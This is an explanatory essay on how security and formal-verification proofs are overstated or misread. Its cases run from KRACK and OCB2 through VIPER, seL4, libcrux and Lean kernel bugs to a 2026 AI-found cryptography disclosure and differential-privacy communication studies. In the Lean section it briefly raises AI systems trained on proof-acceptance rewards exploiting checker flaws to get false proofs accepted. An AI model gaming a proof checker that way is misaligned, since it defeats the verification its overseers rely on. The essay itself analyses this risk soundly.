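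The usual remedy is concrete-security analysis, which puts explicit numbers into the theorem and so shows what parameters the guarantee requires. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers' formula implies that, in this example, even a generator that outputs one bit per step would need an N of more than 10,000 bits before the theorem covered a realistic attacker, which would make it very slow. But explicit numbers help only if people check them, and engineers ignored the CBC bound before Sweet32 even though it was already concrete.

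### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, begins with a four-message handshake in which a device and a router confirm that they share a secret and agree on a fresh key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the fresh key stays secret and that each side is talking to a genuine partner.

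Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, known as KRACK, which undermined WPA2's encryption without contradicting the proof. After the handshake, the device installs the key and numbers the packets it sends. The encryption is safe only if no number repeats under the same key. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard lets the router resend the third message of the handshake. A device that received this message again would reinstall the same key and restart the numbering. An attacker within radio range could cause this and then read some of the traffic without learning the key.

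The proof covered the agreement on a key but didn't model its installation. The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that packet numbers never repeat. Both theorems were true, but neither covered the step between agreeing on a key and encrypting with it. The cryptographer Matthew Green said at the time that researchers had examined the two parts closely, but apparently not how they fitted together.

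The proof therefore supported the restatement "the handshake keeps the key secret" but not "WPA2 is proven secure." The overstatement was easy to make because the paper's title describes a correctness proof of the whole standard. Software updates fixed the problem without a new protocol. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then proved that the patched protocol resists these attacks within a model that includes key installation and packet numbers.

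### OCB2 and a proof that was wrong

An engineer who read the CBC or WPA2 theorem carefully could have seen what it left out, but careful reading would not have helped the users of OCB2, an authenticated encryption (AEAD) scheme. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO included it in a 2009 standard.

In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu found that an attacker who had obtained one message encrypted with OCB2 could forge another that the receiver would accept. Within weeks, Poettering and Iwata extended the attack to reading messages, and the four published the results together as *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019). According to OCB2's security theorem, forgery should have been nearly impossible with so few queries, so the theorem was false.

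The proof for OCB2 relied on a general result about a building block that comes in two versions. That result holds only if the two versions are never used with the same internal setting, and OCB2 breaks this condition when it processes the last block of a message. Reviewers, the standards committee and other cryptographers missed the error for 14 years. ISO dropped OCB2 from the next edition of the standard. The attacks on OCB2 don't work on OCB1 and OCB3, which handle the last block differently.

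A flaw in a security proof doesn't always mean the scheme is broken. People thought the proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption with RSA, showed more than it did. Shoup found the gap in 2001, seven years after publication. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then proved the result people had assumed, though only for OAEP with RSA and with a looser bound, and engineers kept using OAEP.

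A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step in OCB2, because it accepts the use of a general result only when that result's conditions hold. Catching such errors is one reason for the interest in machine-checked proofs and verified cryptographic code. A proof checker would not have prevented KRACK, where the deduction was correct but the model was too narrow. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, raises the same concern about recent AI-generated results. It says that machine-checked proofs remain "highly sensitive" to how the theorem is phrased, and that checking the phrasing often takes a human expert.

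### The joint statement of December 5, 2026

The most recent case is different because the central facts are secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They didn't name any algorithm, describe their methods, or say how much the flaws weaken the cryptography or what resources an attack would require. Both companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

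Provable security assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that nobody has settled how hard these problems are. If somebody finds a faster way to solve one of them, the scheme becomes weaker even though the reduction is still correct. If that is what happened here, then strictly there may have been no misreading and no wrong proof, but an engineer who had restated the proof as "nobody can break this" would have left out the assumption that failed.

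"These findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards" is easy to read too broadly, because it covers only the findings in the joint statement. Days earlier, Anthropic had published work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards, and the joint statement calls that work unrelated. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin says that the lattice result has little immediate practical relevance without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". But the result does suggest that one class of post-quantum algorithms is weaker than another. It would therefore be too strong to say that AI has found nothing against the new standards, even though no practical attack is known.

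### "Immediate and widespread"

Officials had been describing the discoveries for three days by the time the companies spoke. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Its release, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), says that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present a significant threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) omits quantum computing and reports that the NSA called the discoveries themselves a significant threat. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) mentions quantum computing but attributes the assessment to the AI companies.

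The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that the advances don't present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Read literally, this rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Valsorda (2026) pointed out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that an attack only a few rich organizations can afford might be immediate without being widespread.

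Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave both a stronger warning and a stronger reassurance than the American sentence. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. He also said flatly that "there is no immediate threat", that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that the public shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels, so his statements may reflect its own judgment rather than a loose version of the American sentence.

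The headline of the NCSC's written advice called for "urgent action", but the NCSC meant action in line with its existing timelines, which give the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse explained that some organizations had been treating those deadlines as optional.

News reports added more variants. According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the prime minister's office considers the danger "neither imminent nor pervasive". CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) extends the companies' assurance about the public to encryption itself.

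| Source | Date | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies | December 2 | a threat to the cryptography that is both immediate and widespread |
| Whitehouse, in Martin | December 3 | any immediate threat |
| The News International | December 3 | an imminent threat, and also a pervasive one |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | December 5 | an immediate threat to the public |
| CyberScoop | December 6 | an immediate threat to the public or to encryption |

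An algorithm can have serious flaws without any immediate threat to the public, for instance if only people at two companies and a few governments know how to exploit them. CyberScoop also infers that the companies' technology "isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography", but a few paragraphs later it correctly reports that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the flaws only weaken the standards or "crack them completely".

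Other restatements made the danger sound larger. The headline *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) omits "some of". Tangermann (2026) writes in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that the NSA urged "all digital organizations" to switch because of an "imminent threat". The NSA addressed its advice to national security systems, though its release also mentions that nearly all modern technology depends on cryptography. "Imminent" contradicts the three-agency statement unless it refers to a narrow threat.

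### Guessing which algorithm

Since nobody would name the algorithms, engineers tried to infer them. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Much everyday encryption relies on elliptic curves, as do the signatures that authorize bitcoin payments. His main evidence was the NSA's technical advisory, which lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes the common 256-bit curves but neither the larger curve P-384 nor RSA, an older method based on factoring. Bellovin read the advisory similarly.

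Hurst drew a weaker conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would probably have looked the same without a new attack. If so, it is poor evidence about which algorithm the attack affects. In Valsorda's favor, the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems but makes no such exception for 256-bit curves, which NIST had rated stronger. But 2,048-bit RSA is very common in older systems, and that alone could explain the exception.

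Valsorda called his post hastily drafted and labeled its conclusion as likely. Two days later, Wang (2026) cited Valsorda in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* and wrote that the NSA had announced discoveries affecting some systems, "namely elliptic curve cryptography". The NSA had not said that the discoveries affected elliptic curves. Wang reported Valsorda's inference as part of the announcement, although it may turn out to be right.

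The strongest version came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Asked which systems the discovery affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This is defensible as a precaution, because both need replacing before large quantum computers arrive, but many people took it as a report of what was broken. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, adds that when Prince was asked whether 2,048-bit RSA had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that". He later deleted the reply, and within hours he told his followers, "We're not doomed".

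### The market's reaction

Bitcoin fell from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 the next morning, and the whole cryptocurrency market lost around $200 billion in 24 hours. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports a partial recovery to $54,265 later that day. According to Inquisitr, the price was below $41,000 by early December 5, nearly a third lower than before the posts.

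It is hard to say how much of the fall Prince caused. Torpey notes that traders were also weighing the government warnings and that the forced sale of more than $2 billion in positions bought with borrowed money may have accelerated the fall. Coins in four bitcoin wallets untouched since about 2010 had also moved to safer addresses, which could have looked like a warning from someone well informed. The fall also doesn't prove that investors misunderstood anything, since bitcoin is worth less if there is a real chance that 256-bit curves are weak.

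*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of December 5 as a coordinated effort by the companies and the US government to calm people. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) argues that much of the damage was done by then, and that people may be less inclined to believe the next warning. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, but The Rupture Brief reports that it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement didn't say whether elliptic curves were affected, which bitcoin holders most needed to know.

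## How "formally verified" has been used to sell software

A company that sells verified software can gain a good deal if its customers think the proof covers more than it does, whereas engineers who misread a proof about encryption usually had nothing to gain. In the 1980s, publicity for one chip overstated what researchers had proved about it, which led to a lawsuit.

### VIPER, "the mathematically perfect chip"

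Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for systems in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Tests can't cover every combination of a computer's inputs and internal states, so the team also set out to prove that the design was correct.

They described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level specifies what each instruction should do. The second, the "major-state machine", divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory. The third, the block model, describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit. The lowest level describes the individual logic gates. If each level correctly implements the one above it, the gates do what the top level specifies.

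In a paper on the VIPER chip from the end of 1986, quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the RSRE team claimed to have used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification", but made clear that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. The press was less careful, with *New Scientist* calling VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" and *Electronics Weekly* calling it "failsafe". Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed the technology, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, which extended the claim from a design to a physical object.

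NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which examined each link in the verification chain. The table summarizes its findings.

| Link | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | a proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof of over a million steps | hand proof invalid, machine-checked proof complete |
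| Top level to block model | a machine-checked analysis | unfinished |
| Block model to gates | simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | no proof that the patterns covered every case |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the machine-checked work. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987), her first report, is subtitled "the first level", and anyone who cited it without the subtitle would have claimed far more than she had proved. While formalizing the hand proof, she found an error in the major-state description: its check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chips didn't have this error because the manufacturers worked from other descriptions.

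Cohn then tried to connect the top level directly to the block model, so the final argument for the chip did not use her one complete proof. By May 1988 she had a partial proof of more than 7 million steps and had decided that finishing it would take too much work. Addition, subtraction and comparison were among the operations still unresolved.

Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They also found gaps in the specification that a complete proof would not have closed. Its top level doesn't cover negative numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two signed numbers correctly. It also omits what happens when the memory fails to respond in time, although stopping safely in that situation was one of the chip's selling points.

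John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote a foreword to this critical report. Informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips had made him confident that the implementation was correct, but he agreed that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of any physical device.

### The lawsuit

In July 1990, *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER to control railway crossings, was threatening legal action. Windley (1990) passed the article on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The article quotes Cohn's May 1988 warning that people who took the claims as assurance against design failure might cause "catastrophic results". Charter said it hadn't seen her report until mid-1989. The ministry replied that the dispute was about "interpretation of the words" used to describe VIPER's dependability.

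According to MacKenzie, Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging in part that calling VIPER proved had misrepresented the chip. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. In May 1991, a defence minister called the matter a "debate among theoreticians", according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. He said that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design, that the chip was more rigorously tested than any other microprocessor on the market, and that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system.

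The minister seems to have been right about the errors, since MacKenzie also reports that nobody had found a bug in the chips. Customers were getting an unusually well-checked processor, but not the proof that was advertised. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended the word "proof" by arguing that if only fully formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproven. This is a good answer to the complaint that parts of the argument were informal. But the hand proof was invalid, and nobody had shown that the test patterns covered every case, so the argument would have been incomplete by the ordinary standards of mathematics too.

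In April 1991, a month before the minister's answer, the ministry had also adopted the strict meaning for its own purchases. In a new standard for safety-critical software, it distinguished a "formal proof" from a "rigorous argument" and said that a rigorous argument was "no substitute" for a formal proof.

The overstatement may not have ruined Charter. VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and engineers were reluctant to give up familiar chips whose bugs they already knew. The ministry's own policy prevented it from requiring VIPER in defence projects, and only one such project had adopted the chip.

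### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people most certain about a technology tend to be those who have committed themselves to it but didn't produce the knowledge about it, such as buyers and program managers. The people who produce that knowledge know the technology's weak points and tend to have doubts. Outsiders who distrust the institution behind it, or prefer a rival, also have doubts. The title refers to a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, where the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

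Much of the VIPER story fits this pattern. Cohn, who had done the proofs, warned against relying on them, while Charter staked its business on them. The critics in Austin, Texas, worked for a company developing its own verified microprocessor. But the RSRE researchers wrote that they had used formal methods to prove the design, even though they knew which links in the proof were missing. John Cullyer, who had led the team, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of the NASA review. Ignorance of the details can explain why the customers and the press were certain, but not why the researchers made the original claim.

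### seL4 and the "unhackable" drones

The developers of the seL4 microkernel publish the assumptions behind their proofs, so customers don't have to learn them from critics, as Charter's customers did. The central theorem is that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces limits on which programs can read or change which parts of memory.

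In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 on a small drone and an unmanned helicopter. It let hired attackers start from inside one part of the onboard software, and they failed to break out of it. Press reports described the results as "unhackable", a word Murray and van Oorschot also found on many web pages about seL4.

The theorem covers only the kernel, but a drone also has flight software, a radio link and usually a satellite navigation receiver. An attacker who jams the radio or broadcasts a false navigation signal may bring the drone down without the kernel violating its specification. The failed attacks are useful evidence about the larger system, but this evidence comes from a test and depends on the attackers' skill and the time they had. A fair restatement would be that an attacker who takes over one program can't use a flaw in the kernel's verified code to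 take over the others, if the kernel is set up to separate them and the published assumptions hold.

Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, criticizes a common picture of verification in which people know nothing until the proof is finished and then know everything. A speaker at one seminar drew it as a flat line with a jump at the end. Paulson instead describes verification as a series of separate results. Someone can prove that a sorting program puts its output in order, then that it loses none of the records, and learn something each time. No real system can be completely verified, because any model of the hardware could be more detailed, down to particle physics. He adds that bugs do not turn up in seL4's verified sections. That record is impressive, but the proofs do not support calling seL4 "unhackable".

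### libcrux and "the highest level of assurance"

According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen promoted its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". The cryptographer Karthikeyan Bhargavan is Cryspen's chief research scientist. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, has a commercial as well as a technical interest in the dispute, because his company sells security services in the same field. Some later versions of his texts call Cryspen "CE Labs".

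In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction missing from some machines. In February 2026, Symbolic Software reported further problems. A companion library, hpke-rs, numbered its messages with a counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion. Reusing a number can expose messages, as it did in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. Other findings were minor, such as a flaw that reduced a key's randomness from 256 bits to 251, which Symbolic Software says is still secure against guessing.

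The June 2026 version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine are in code that no proof covered, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the specifications and proofs themselves.

Cryspen replied on February 12, before Kobeissi had published any of those four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says outright that a verified library can have bugs. He argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of error from large parts of a program, which lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that libcrux partly reuses. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source and add 1,800 lines of support code. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in the support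 code, though the team twice had to correct a specification.

On libcrux, Bhargavan makes these points:

- Cryspen has verified many of the core modules but not all of the code, and the repository documents which properties it has proved for each part.
- The proofs depend on the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries, all of which need testing and review.
- Cryspen doesn't guarantee that the compiled program is safe from attacks that measure its timing.
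- The library is an early release, and customers should ask Cryspen whether it is mature enough for their purpose.
- Two recent bugs were in unverified code, and he had introduced one of them himself.
- "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."
- Every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

He also says that Cryspen always explains these limits to its users and has begun revising its website and documentation to reflect them better, and that critics should work constructively and allow time for investigation. His account is far more careful than "the highest level of assurance", but he doesn't mention hpke-rs or its message counter.

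Symbolic Software responded the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). One of the bugs concerns ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, which shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder has the same effect as rounding, so the correct formula, ignoring the remainder, is

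(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664, the right constant for the neighboring function that shortens the numbers, instead of 2^(d−1). With d = 1 and x = 1, the specification gives 2,496, while the standard requires 1,665. The program itself used the correct formula. Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly when it says that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for each value of d it lists. When d = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

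No valid proof could show that a correct program matches this incorrect specification. Nobody noticed the error because Cryspen's build settings "admitted" the relevant module, so the proof tool accepted its claims without checking them. Computer Things describes this feature as convenient for outlining a proof but dangerous if left on.

Another proof relied on the statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The tool skipped the module containing that proof by default because checking it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the check. Cryspen's status table still listed the module as proved correct. The build settings that Symbolic Software quotes are hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again.

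His claim about the verified code might be true if read strictly. The ML-KEM program gave the right answers, and code whose proof nobody has checked arguably isn't verified code. But on that reading the status table was wrong, and customers couldn't easily tell which modules the claim covered. Symbolic Software's title is also imprecise, since "bugs in verified code" suggests a program that malfunctions.

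Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. According to his paper, the two projects differ significantly in how systematically they document the limits, whether they run the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. The comparison suggests that such gaps are common in verified cryptography, but that a company can choose how openly to report them.

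### lean-zip and a misleading title

In the cases so far, the publicity claimed more than the proofs supported. In April 2026, however, a test of a verified program led to a write-up whose title understated the evidence.

Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* summarizes the announcement as a claim that the program was "entirely free of implementation bugs". One of the main theorems says that

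decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data under one gigabyte. This round-trip theorem alone would also hold for a program that copied the data unchanged in both directions, though the project has other proofs about the compression method. It doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't compress itself, and an attacker can send a file made by any means.

The post's author removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then told it to look for flaws. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executed the program more than 105 million times, and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use from this result, because fuzzers deliberately choose strange inputs. But the result is strong evidence in lean-zip's favor, since compression libraries written in C have had memory errors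 for decades.

Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The sum starts again from zero after 2^64 − 1, so for the largest possible n it comes out as 23, and the program may write a huge amount of data into 23 bytes of space. A 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size can trigger this.

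The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code took the size a file gave for its contents without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed. No theorem covered the archive reader, and the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

The title is defensible if "this program" means everything a user runs. In an online discussion, the author argued that a victim of a buffer overflow would not be consoled to hear that the bug was in the runtime. Several programmers answered that the title had led them to expect a flaw in the proof or in Lean's proof checker. Someone who read only the title could easily conclude that Lean had certified something false, and that proofs therefore don't prevent bugs. In fact, the verified code came through the test clean, and the body of the post says so clearly and calls this the remarkable result.

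*Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022), which describes proofs by the company Galois, warns that one bug in a verified system can severely reduce trust in formal verification as a whole, even if the bug is outside the verified parts. The risk is greater when the announcement promised a bug-free program, because any bug then seems to refute the proof.

### "Checked in Lean" after July 2026

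In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing, reusing and explaining it, and that nobody does this with long machine-made verifications. Their critics replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, whatever anybody thinks of it. Both arguments apply to Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hardly anyone will read it, so confidence in the proof depends heavily on Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks each step.

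On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but it was false. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traces the error to how the kernel handled user-defined data types, which can have parameters. If a type never used one of its parameters, the kernel could drop that parameter while processing a definition that contained the type, without checking what was in it. An invalid expression hidden there could lead to a proof of a contradiction and, since every statement follows from a contradiction, to a proof of "any other theorem" (Lean, 2026).

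Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day, three days after Kumar published.

Using a second checker might not have helped. Nanoda, an independent program that checks Lean proofs, didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one until about a week earlier, and the false disproof exploited both. Another checker, lean4lean, had copied the faulty part of the kernel's design.

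Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had corrected another flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's August release fixed several more, including one that OpenAI's internal models had found and one that had led nanoda to accept a false proof too. In October 2025, Computer Things had described errors in proof checkers as much rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong. That may still be true of ordinary work, but AI models can now search for such errors.

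These discoveries don't justify the restatement "proofs in Lean can't be trusted". The Collatz exploit had to send a specially built definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that people normally write in would have rejected it. A mathematician is very unlikely to do this by accident, and the July and August notices don't report any genuine theorem turning out to be false. The risk is greater when the proof comes from someone who wants to cheat, or from an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted. Lean recommends the tool comparator for such proofs, but the Collatz bug also got past it, so its developers advise using current versions of both the kernel and nanoda.

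Even an error-free kernel can accept a proof that relies on software outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a tiny false proof that Lean marked as checked. By Lean's definition, cutting a one-character piece from a text at an absurdly distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The proof used both answers to derive a contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, because the compiler's correctness was one of the proof's explicit assumptions. Lean's list of the proof's axioms would have shown this assumption, but the check mark alone didn't.

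"Checked in Lean" therefore means that a particular version of the kernel accepted a proof of a specific formal statement from a specific list of axioms. It doesn't settle whether that statement expresses the original question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that the question exists in papers, examples and mathematicians' shared understanding, so a machine has no formal text to compare the statement with. As checking becomes automatic, more depends on the person who makes that comparison. Cryspen's ML-KEM specification had the wrong constant from its first version in August 2024, and nobody reported the mistake publicly until February 2026.

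## Experiments on what readers understand

Readers can disbelieve an overstated headline or misunderstand an accurate sentence, so researchers have to show people a wording and ask them questions to find out what it makes them believe. They have done this most often with differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one person's data can change what an organization publishes.

Differential privacy protects against different threats depending on who adds the noise. In the central model, an organization collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. Hackers, employees and courts may still be able to access the true data. In the local model, each person's phone or computer randomizes the data before sending it, so the organization never has the true data. The US Census Bureau uses the central model, while Apple and Google have used the local model to study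 how people use their browsers.

### Descriptions that promise too much

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work. Most didn't distinguish between the local and central models of differential privacy. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six themes and chose or wrote one typical description for each.

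They then asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine giving their salary to a pay-transparency project or their medical records to a research charity. Most participants read one of the six descriptions, while a control group read nothing about privacy protection. Everyone then judged whether their information could leak in each of six ways. The table shows which leaks people were significantly less likely to expect after reading each description.

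| Typical phrase | Leaks that readers expected less |
|---|---|
| "the gold standard in data privacy and protection" | hackers, published graphs |
| "injects statistical noise into collected data" | hackers, data analysts, published graphs, other organizations |
| "without compromising an individual's privacy" | data analysts, published graphs |
| "used by companies like Apple and Uber" | hackers, data analysts |
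| "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" | hackers, courts, data analysts, published graphs, other organizations |
| "a mathematically rigorous means" | data analysts, published graphs, other organizations |

All 18 of these raised expectations are correct under the local model, but under a typical central deployment only the five about published graphs are correct and the other 13 are too strong. The phrase "gold standard" doesn't explain how the protection works, yet it nearly doubled the odds that a reader thought hackers couldn't get the data. "Almost no risk" multiplied those odds by about 2.6.

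The researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the 18 could easily be flukes, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, about 60% wanted to know more about the risk of their data reaching other organizations before they decided, but only 41% wanted to know more about published graphs, the one leak that the central model prevents. Cummings and colleagues think that most readers saw a description that didn't address their own worry, which is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

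### Protection that readers didn't believe in

Readers also make the opposite mistake. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, asked American adults to share a record of which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. The participants thought the request was real, but the researchers didn't collect any browsing data. The method was local, meaning that each yes or no in the record would have a 49% chance of being reversed before it left the participant's browser. All the explanations made clear that the researchers would see only the altered record.

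Two of the questions asked whether an attacker who stole the data would know for certain which websites a person had visited, and whether the researchers would. The correct answer to both was no, because the attacker and the researchers would have the same altered record. In the first survey, of 365 people, 59% were right about the attacker but only 29% were right about the researchers, so at least 30% answered the two questions differently. In a second survey, of 308 people, 59% were right about the attacker and 39% about the researchers.

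These results fit the findings about descriptions. Many people seem to assume that a privacy tool keeps hackers out but lets the organization see everything. This belief overstates the protection against hackers under the central model and understates the protection against the organization under the local model. It also seems hard to change, since none of the six descriptions Cummings and colleagues tested significantly changed what people expected the organization to learn.

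Most participants in the browsing study also felt that they had understood the explanation well, but on average they answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Describing the process rather than its outcome made no significant difference, and neither did adding an animation. Haste may explain part of the low score, because people who spent more than seven minutes on the survey scored about half a point higher out of four.

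The second survey also tested whether vague wording persuades people to accept weak protection. Some participants read text adapted from Uber or Apple, and others read the researchers' own explanation of how many answers would change. The chance of reversing each answer was 49%, 25% or 1%. At 1%, about 198 of the 200 answers would still be true, so the protection would be almost worthless. Neither the wording nor the strength of the protection had a significant effect on sharing, and 76% of participants gave the same answer before and after reading about the protection. Many said they had nothing to hide or wanted to help. People might be more careful with a company than with university researchers.

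The Apple-style text also shows how an accurate number can mislead someone who knows a little about the subject. The version with the strongest protection listed an epsilon of 9, which many experts would consider weak. But 9 is the total for all 200 answers, and each answer contributes only ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. The protection for a single website is therefore much stronger than the total suggests, since an observer who starts at even odds about that website ends up only 51% sure.

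### Telling readers who can see their data

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) tested explanations that describe the mechanism of differential privacy and others that give only its consequences. One of its experiments involved 599 online workers. Readers generally struggled, but they did better when the text said what could happen to their data.

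In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) used one of those texts as a benchmark in a survey of 698 people about donating medical records. The central version includes the warning that personal information "may be leaked if the organization's database is compromised". The researchers compared it with a table modeled on food nutrition labels. The table has separate rows for people who view published charts, hackers, police with a court order, employees and partner organizations, and each row shows whether that group could see the reader's information.

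Participants then judged five true-or-false statements about who could learn their medical history. Those who saw the table, alone or with other text, got about one more answer right than those who read the benchmark. Texts without the table did not significantly improve scores, whether they described the mechanism, compared the noise to a "disguise", or did both.

One extra correct answer out of five is a sizable gain, but the table's five rows match the five statements, and participants could look back at the table while answering. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like "teaching to the test" and reply that it isn't a problem if these are the right things to ask about. That is a reasonable defense of the table as a reference, but it leaves open whether readers could answer questions the table doesn't cover.

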